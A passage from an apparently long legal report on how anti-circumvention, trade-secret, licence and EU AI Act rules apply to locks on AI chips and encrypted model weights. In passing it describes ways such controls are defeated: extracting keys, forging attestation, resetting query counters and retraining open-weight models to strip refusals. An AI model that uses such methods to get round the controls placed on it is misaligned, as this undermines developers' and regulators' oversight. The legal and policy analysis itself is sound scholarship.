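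The US government has addressed this through an export rule rather than a control built into the chip. Since 19 November 2026, the rule has required a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China. Enforcing it requires information about customers, which a location check does not collect. A flexHEG could in principle check what a chip was computing, but someone outside the device would still need to establish who had ordered the work.

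## Laws against circumvention and the rights of device owners

Export rules bind the companies that sell AI chips or rent them out, but other laws, including those against circumvention, apply directly to an owner who breaks a lock. Anti-circumvention laws increase the penalty the owner can expect. They also ban the sale of tampering tools, which can keep tampering from becoming much easier once someone has worked out the first attack.

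Lawyers call such a lock a technological protection measure. In the United States, the main rule is section 1201 of the copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Because section 1201 is part of copyright law, it protects a lock only if the lock guards a copyrighted work, and it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights.

### What section 1201 forbids

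The statute, as reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, contains three bans:

- **The act.** Nobody may circumvent a measure that "effectively controls access" to a protected work.
- **Tools for getting access.** Nobody may make, import, sell or otherwise supply a tool or service that is primarily designed to circumvent such a measure, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose.
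- **Tools for copying.** The same tests apply to tools that defeat a measure protecting one of the copyright owner's rights, such as a block on copying. The act itself needs no separate ban, since someone who makes an unlawful copy already infringes copyright.

A measure effectively controls access to a work if, in ordinary operation, it requires users to apply information or a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. This definition does not depend on how hard the measure is to break. In 2000, a federal court in New York rejected the argument that CSS, the DVD system with 40-bit keys, was too weak to qualify. The law can therefore protect a measure that would get no rating from an evaluation laboratory.

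To circumvent means to decrypt, bypass, remove, deactivate or impair the measure without the copyright owner's authority. The device owner's permission makes no difference under this definition.

A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or tool for it, or instead award the actual losses and the offender's profits. Wilful circumvention for financial gain is a crime, with up to five years in prison for a first offence. An operator that unlocked 1,000 chips could owe up to $2.5 million under the per-act award, which is little compared with the price of the chips.

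Several permanent exceptions bear on owner-held devices:

| Exception | What it allows | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Analysing the parts of a program that another program needs to work with it | The person must have a lawful right to use the program and no other purpose |
| Encryption research | Looking for flaws in the encryption of published works | The researcher must first try in good faith to get permission |
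| Security testing | Testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a computer | The computer's owner or operator must agree, and the test must not infringe copyright |

Under the security-testing exception, the hospital could check whether the TEE leaks, because it owns the server and can authorise the test itself. The exception would not let it keep the weights for unlicensed use. The encryption exception may not help, because it covers only published works, and a developer that delivers a model to a few customers in confidence may not have published it.

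Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, for classes of works whose lawful use the ban hinders. These exemptions lift the ban on circumvention but not the ban on supplying tools for it, so an owner who has an exemption but lacks the skill to use it still cannot lawfully buy a tool.

### The hospital's encrypted model

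Encrypted weights fit most of the statute's elements well. The decryption key is information the hospital's server needs to access the weights, and the server receives it with the developer's authority. If the hospital extracted the key and decrypted the weights on another machine, it would be decrypting without that authority. Restoring a backup to reset the query counter does not decrypt anything, but a court could still regard it as bypassing the access control.

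Most district courts have held that using valid credentials, even without permission, is not circumvention, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). If the hospital shared its password with another clinic, it would breach its contract but probably not violate section 1201. A forged attestation report is harder to classify. Its signature is valid, but the hospital had to extract the signing key from protected hardware, which looks more like circumvention than sharing a password does.

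Someone who published a program for extracting keys from this type of server could be liable under the ban on tools, even if they had never accessed a licensed model. This matters for a class break because the ban applies to the person who makes the attack easy for others.

All of this assumes that the weights are "a work protected under this title".

### Are weights a copyrightable work?

The Copyright Office wrote in 2024 that the copyrightability of generative AI models "has not been conclusively determined". A developer can argue for protection in two ways.

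One argument is that model weights are a computer program. US law defines a program as statements or instructions used "directly or indirectly" in a computer to bring about a result. Weights determine the result, but they are numbers that another program multiplies and adds, so they look more like that program's data than instructions.

The other argument relies on the developer's choices. People choose the training data and the model's structure, write example answers and decide when to stop training. Similarly, a photographer owns the copyright in a picture without having placed each grain of silver on the film. The comparison is limited because the photographer can foresee the picture, whereas the developer cannot predict any individual weight and would get different weights by starting from different random numbers.

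The Copyright Office requires a human author, and its January 2025 report on works made with AI concluded that writing prompts does not by itself give a person enough control over the output to be its author. Two months later, a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that the law requires a human author, and in 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The report and the ruling concern what AI systems produce, not their weights, but the same objection applies to the weights because an automatic procedure sets them.

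The cost of training does not strengthen the developer's claim to copyright in the weights either. The Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, that labour without creativity is not enough for copyright. Copyright also excludes methods of operation, and weights are almost entirely functional.

Some models contain passages from other people's books or articles. Mondaq's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-opens The Door On The Copyright Office's AI Training Report* (2026) describes the Office's draft view that memorising and reproducing such material can infringe copyright. The weights might then contain a protected work. But that work would belong to the novelist or newspaper, who may never have given the developer permission to use it, so it is an awkward basis for the developer's own claim.

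If the weights are not a copyrightable work, section 1201 does not forbid decrypting them, and copyright does not forbid copying them afterwards. A developer can reduce this risk by encrypting the weights together with the software that runs them, because copyright protects the software. A hospital that broke the encryption would then also gain access to a protected program. Whether that would violate section 1201 depends on how courts treat locks whose real purpose is to guard something other than the program.

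### Garage doors and toner cartridges

The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* examines a group of durable-goods lawsuits, which critics saw as attempts to suppress competition. Two appeals-court decisions from 2004 are the most important for usage controls.

In *Chamberlain v. Skylink*, a maker of garage-door openers sued a company that sold a universal remote that bypassed a security code in the opener's software. The court ruled against the maker because section 1201 covers only access that has a reasonable relationship to the rights that copyright protects, and people who opened their own garage doors infringed no copyright.

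In *Lexmark v. Static Control*, a printer ran its control program only if a chip in the toner cartridge passed a check. Static Control sold chips that passed the check. The court found that the check did not control access to the program, because anyone who bought the printer could read the code directly from its memory.

Another appeals court rejected *Chamberlain*'s requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a program that played an online game automatically. It held that breaking an access control can be unlawful without any link to infringement. A developer would prefer to sue in that court's territory, which includes California.

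In *Lexmark*, printer owners could read the code without bypassing the lock. That reasoning doesn't help the hospital, which has no other way to read the encrypted weights. *Chamberlain* might help if the weights are not a copyrightable work and the accompanying software is only a pretext for invoking the anti-circumvention law.

The licence check in a restricted AI chip is closer to the garage door in *Chamberlain*, because the chip's owner wants computing power, which is not a copyrighted work. The chip's firmware is a protected program, though, and if owners cannot read it, a court that follows *MDY* might find that the check controls access to it. Under *Chamberlain*, the owner would probably win. A government that wants to punish the removal of such a check should therefore write a separate law. Section 1201 does not require computing products to respond to any particular protection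 measure, so it does not require chip makers to build in the check either.

The case for applying anti-circumvention law is weakest for an open-weight model's refusals. Anyone who downloads the model can already read every weight, so retraining it to remove the refusals doesn't bypass any control on access. In the 2024 rulemaking, the licensors of the DVD and Blu-ray protection systems argued similarly that someone who gets past an online model's guardrails gains no additional access to the underlying work.

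### The European rules

EU law has two sets of rules on circumvention. Article 6 of the 2001 copyright directive (2001/29) covers most works, while Directive 2009/24 covers computer programs. Which set applies to a model depends on how the law classifies its weights.

| | Section 1201 | Directive 2001/29, Article 6 | Directive 2009/24, Article 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lock guards | Copyrighted works | Works, related rights such as those in recordings, and databases | Computer programs |
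| Ban on the act | Yes, for access controls | Yes, if the person knows or should know what they are doing | No |
| Ban on tools | If circumvention is the main design purpose, the main commercial use or the advertised use | Similar tests, including possession for commercial purposes | Only if circumvention is the tool's sole intended purpose |

If weights count as a program, a hospital that broke the encryption would not breach Article 7 by that act alone, although copying the program without permission could still infringe copyright. A seller of tools for breaking the encryption could avoid Article 7's ban by showing that the tools have another genuine use. If weights count as some other kind of copyright work, the stricter 2001 rules apply. If they are not a copyright work at all, a developer might rely on the EU's special right in databases, which protects investment and does not require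 a creative author.

The database claim has two weaknesses. The law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that the relevant investment is in collecting existing data, but a developer spends its money on creating the weights.

The Court addressed a related question about data in *Sony v. Datel* (2024), which concerned software that let players cheat by changing values in a game console's memory. It held that the directive on programs does not protect the content of variables that a program uses while running, if that content does not enable anyone to reproduce the program. Weights differ from these variables because they stay fixed while the model runs, but the decision makes it harder to argue that everything a program reads is part of the program.

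In *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014), Nintendo objected to devices that let its consoles run games and other software it had not approved. The Court decided that the 2001 directive applied because a video game is more than a program: its pictures and sounds are creative works in their own right. It also decided that a protection measure can be partly in the console and partly in the game. This second ruling would help a developer whose model is protected by encryption that works together with the processor's TEE. The first ruling helps less, because it requires a creative element beyond the program, and the model's weights may not contain one.

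The same judgment limits how much a lock may restrict, through a test that has no equivalent in Section 1201. National courts must consider whether the measure is proportionate, whether another measure would interfere less with lawful activities at a comparable cost, and what people actually use the circumvention devices for. A lock that only keeps the hospital from reading the weights should pass this test more easily than one that also stops it from running its own programs on the server.

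The directive on programs also gives lawful users rights that a contract cannot remove. They may observe, study and test a program while running it as the licence allows, and may decompile it if that is indispensable to making other software work with it. In *Top System* (2021), the Court held that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors, subject to any specific terms in the contract.

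### Trade secrets

Trade-secret protection does not depend on authorship. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU's Directive 2016/943 both protect information that has commercial value because it is secret, if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Encrypted weights easily fit this description. A security certificate could serve as evidence of reasonable steps, although the hospital might reply that the certificate assumed a locked room and that the developer knew the hospital held the key.

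Trade secret law gives device owners one large advantage. Under the American statute, reverse engineering is not an improper means of learning a secret. The European directive allows anyone to take apart a product that is lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. Someone who buys an AI chip in the ordinary way and works out how its licence check functions has therefore not stolen a trade secret.

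If the hospital promises by contract not to extract the weights and to keep them confidential, extracting them becomes unlawful under the European directive and may count as a breach of a duty of secrecy in the United States. Standard terms that only ban reverse engineering are less certain to have that effect. The phone app's developer has only such terms, and it has released the app to the public.

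Trade-secret law also offers weak protection after a leak. The person who publishes the weights is liable, and so is a competitor who uses them knowing where they came from. But weights that anyone can download eventually lose their trade-secret status, and someone who copied them without reason to suspect a leak has not broken these laws.

### Licences for downloadable models

Developers of open-weight models rely mainly on licences to control how the models are used. The licence for Meta's Llama 4 forbids the uses listed in a separate policy and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence and the user must then delete the model, but Meta has no technical means of checking that the user has done so.

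Some licences go further and reserve a right to interfere with use. The licence for the first versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022, reserved the right to restrict use that violated it, "remotely or otherwise". Google used the same words in its terms for the Gemma 3 models in 2025, but released Gemma 4 in 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such clause.

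A clause of this kind does not create a usage control, because the weights are a file on someone's computer and Google has no connection through which to switch them off. The clause would matter if the developer also supplied software that contacted a server, because the user would then find it harder to claim that the developer had disabled the software without permission.

The doubt about copyright affects these licences too. Anyone who copies a protected work needs permission, so the licence terms bind everyone who wants to make a copy. If copyright does not protect weights, the terms are only a contract with the person who accepted them. A user who received a copy from a stranger, with the refusals and the licence file removed, may never have accepted any terms.

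| | Anti-circumvention law | Trade-secret law | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's server | Applies if the weights are a work; uncertain if only the software is | Strong while the weights remain secret | Signed, with a known customer |
| Phone app | Same question, with many unknown owners | Weaker | Standard terms |
| Restricted AI chip | Doubtful, since the check guards computing power | Little help against reverse engineering | Binds the buyer, but not necessarily later owners |
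| Open-weight model | Refusals do not control access to the weights | None, because the weights are public | Depends on the licence and on who accepted it |

### What the AI Act requires after release

While the laws above restrain the owner, the EU's AI Act places duties on the developer, which it calls the provider. The strictest duties apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training a model with 6.9 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²² operations by the usual rule of thumb, some 240 times fewer, so many downloadable models fall far below the threshold.

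Above that threshold, Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including by simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. These duties continue after the model goes on sale. A provider that delivered such a model in encrypted form to a hospital would have to consider theft from the hospital's server as part of its security duty.

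Securing a model's weights against theft is pointless once anyone can download them, so the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 ends its security commitments for a model at that point. The duty to reduce risks remains, and the Code asks for safeguards that are robust against attacks such as retraining, taking into account how the provider releases the model. Such safeguards have repeatedly failed in tests, so a provider that takes this duty seriously may have to reduce risks before release, for instance by filtering the training data, or else keep the weights private.

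The Act doesn't require a provider to control what each downloader does with its model. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall can remove the official download but not copies that people have already downloaded.

Someone who removes a model's refusals does not usually take on the provider's duties. As a rough test, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a person who modifies a model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. If a model was originally trained on a trillion tokens, retraining it on 300 million uses about 0.03% of that computing power. Other laws still apply to what the person does with the modified model.

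A developer who restricts usage in a licence can also lose an exemption. The Act exempts open-source models without systemic risk from some documentation duties, but according to the guidelines, a licence that limits commercial use or the number of users does not count as open source.

### The owner's case

Many owners and their advocates object to the whole arrangement. Their argument can be set out in five premises:

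1. Someone who buys a device may use it in any way that does not wrong others.
2. A lock that prevents repair takes away part of what the buyer paid for.
3. Manufacturers use locks to exclude competitors.
4. Nobody should have to trust a lock that independent researchers may not examine.
5. A computer should obey its owner.

The conclusion is that the law should not punish people for breaking a lock on their own device if what they do afterwards is lawful. A person can accept it because of the first two or three premises and still reject the last one, which is the most far-reaching.

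#### Property

In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), a dispute over toner cartridges, the US Supreme Court held that a company that sells a patented product can no longer use its patent to control what the buyer does with it, although a contract may still bind the buyer. A chip maker therefore could not sue a customer for patent infringement merely for using a purchased chip in a way the maker had forbidden.

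Developers can reply that the hospital bought the server but only licensed the model, so owning the server gives it no rights in the model. This is persuasive for the weights but not for a restricted chip, which the operator has bought outright. Whoever restricts the chip has to argue that the forbidden use would wrong others, for example by helping a hostile state's weapons programme. That is a political judgement about the use, and owning the chip does not settle it.

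The Copyright Alliance's *Anti-Circumvention of Technological Protection Measures* responds on behalf of rights holders that access controls encourage copyright owners to offer works in new forms, and that breaking a control can do the same harm as infringement even when it is not infringement itself. The same reasoning applies to the hospital, since a developer without legal protection might refuse to deliver its model. The Copyright Alliance also argues that allowing circumvention tools for some purposes would "swallow the rule", because nobody can confine a tool to those purposes.

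#### Repair and competition

Since 2021, an exemption has let owners of medical devices, such as hospitals, and independent technicians get past locks on the devices to diagnose and repair them. Manufacturers challenged the exemption, but on 1 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge and held that using the software for repair is fair use (Weld, 2026, *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*).

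A right to repair is a modest demand, because repair restores a device to its normal state. A repair exemption could let a technician fix a hospital's scanner that contains an AI model, but it would not let the hospital remove a query limit that was working as designed. However, a technician who opens an AI server to replace a memory module has the same access as an attacker.

Owners of data-centre hardware have less protection. In the 2024 rulemaking, repair advocates asked for an exemption for commercial and industrial equipment. This would have included what ITI and TechNet, two technology industry groups, called "enterprise information technology" in a letter. The Librarian granted the exemption only for equipment that prepares food in shops and restaurants, such as ice-cream machines. An EU directive on repair, which has applied since 31 July 2026, bars manufacturers from using hardware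 or software to obstruct repairs without a legitimate reason. It covers servers, but only those that consumers bought.

The toner and garage-door cases support the competition premise, because the locks kept rival products out. In the medical dispute, manufacturers argued that they license servicing software separately from the device, according to the investor newsletter *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026). Gayed calls this "the whole business model in one sentence". A model developer could likewise use attestation to approve only servers from a commercial partner. It might also have good security reasons for rejecting other servers, so a competition authority would have to examine the reasons in each case. Allowing every owner to break the lock is a less targeted remedy than stopping an abusive manufacturer.

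#### Research on locked systems

Independent researchers found many of the weaknesses that certification missed, including EUCLEAK and the memory-bus attacks. A temporary exemption protects good-faith security research on programs in lawfully acquired devices, and it can cover a university that buys a server to test its TEE. But the exemption applies to computer programs, so it might not cover decrypting model weights for research if weights turned out to be a protected work of another kind.

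A biased answer from a model is not necessarily a security flaw, so Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a separate exemption to study bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics supported a wider exemption for research on "trustworthiness", which included discrimination and other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of such research. Opponents replied that the request was too broad and that nobody had identified which locks prevented the research.

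The U.S. Copyright Office refused the proposed exemption for AI security research in October 2024, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. The Office agreed that the research was valuable and that any copying it involved was likely fair use, but it found that section 1201 was not causing the researchers' problem. They studied models on the developers' own servers, where a developer can close an account for breaking the terms of service, and an exemption would not prevent that. The Office also found that opening a new account after a ban is not circumvention, and it saw no evidence in the record that the services' safeguards control access to copyrighted works.

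The Office noted that researchers had reported no obstacle with open-weight models. According to one study in the record, independent testing concentrated on Meta's models because researchers could download them and use them without the risk of having their accounts cancelled.

The refusal therefore does not settle the case of an encrypted model on hardware that the user owns. The developer cannot close an account on a server that the researcher owns and has already unlocked, and the encryption is the kind of measure that section 1201 describes. A researcher at the hospital who wanted to examine the weights for hidden bias would have a better argument that section 1201 prevents the work. But the Office requires evidence of an actual or likely effect within three years, which a hypothetical example cannot provide.

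The next opportunity is the rulemaking that began in June 2026. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing all existing exemptions until October 2030 except the one for medical device repair, which must go through the full procedure again because of opposition. Gayed names the opponents as AdvaMed (the device makers' association), Philips, and a coalition of film, music and game companies. He reports that the security-research exemption is among those due for renewal.

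The Office has grouped the proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. It set deadlines of 7 December 2026 for supporters' evidence, 22 February 2027 for opponents and 22 March for replies. Gayed's partial list of the classes includes repair, video games and software on smart televisions, but not AI research.

Congress may also change who decides. Techdirt, a technology news site, reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in June 2026 that would end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Copyright Office. The bill, which Techdirt opposes, would also give several of the Library's powers to the Register of Copyrights, whom the president would appoint.

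#### A device that obeys its owner

The fifth premise has shaped version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3), a widely used software licence from 2007. It addresses devices that contain free software but block altered versions of it from running. A company that sells such a device to consumers must supply whatever the buyer needs to install a modified version, including any keys. Anyone who distributes software under the licence also gives up the right to treat circumvention as unlawful when it results from using the freedoms the licence grants.

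The rule applies only to products for personal or household use, so it would cover a phone but not a data-centre server. It does not apply if nobody, including the manufacturer, can install new software on the device. A network operator may also refuse access to a modified device that harms the network's operation or breaks its rules. Linux, the operating system kernel on most servers, remains under version 2 of the licence, which has no such provision about installation keys.

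In *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003), Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, proposed an "owner override" for attestation. He accepted that protected memory and attestation can help an owner detect malicious software, but he worried that other companies could use attestation to dictate which programs the owner runs. The override would let a physically present owner make the computer attest to software of the owner's choice, whatever was actually running. A remote intruder could not use the override, so the owner could still use attestation to detect tampering by others.

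The override would defeat attested key release on the hospital's server. The hospital could make the server report the approved software while running a program that copied the weights, and the developer would receive a valid signature. A developer that knew the server had an override would withhold the key. Under Schoen's proposal, attestation would still protect the owner, but others could not rely on it to restrict what the owner does.

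Supporters of attestation answer that the hospital is free to refuse the arrangement. It can run an open-weight model on an ordinary server, or buy an attesting server to use the developer's better model. The hospital and the developer both benefit when the hospital can prove that it is keeping its promise, and an override would remove that proof.

This answer depends on the owner having an alternative. A phone owner's bank, employer and most paid apps may all require attestation, so refusing it would mean giving up much of what the phone is for. If a government required a licence check in every advanced AI chip, a data-centre operator could not avoid the control by switching to another supplier that followed the same rule.
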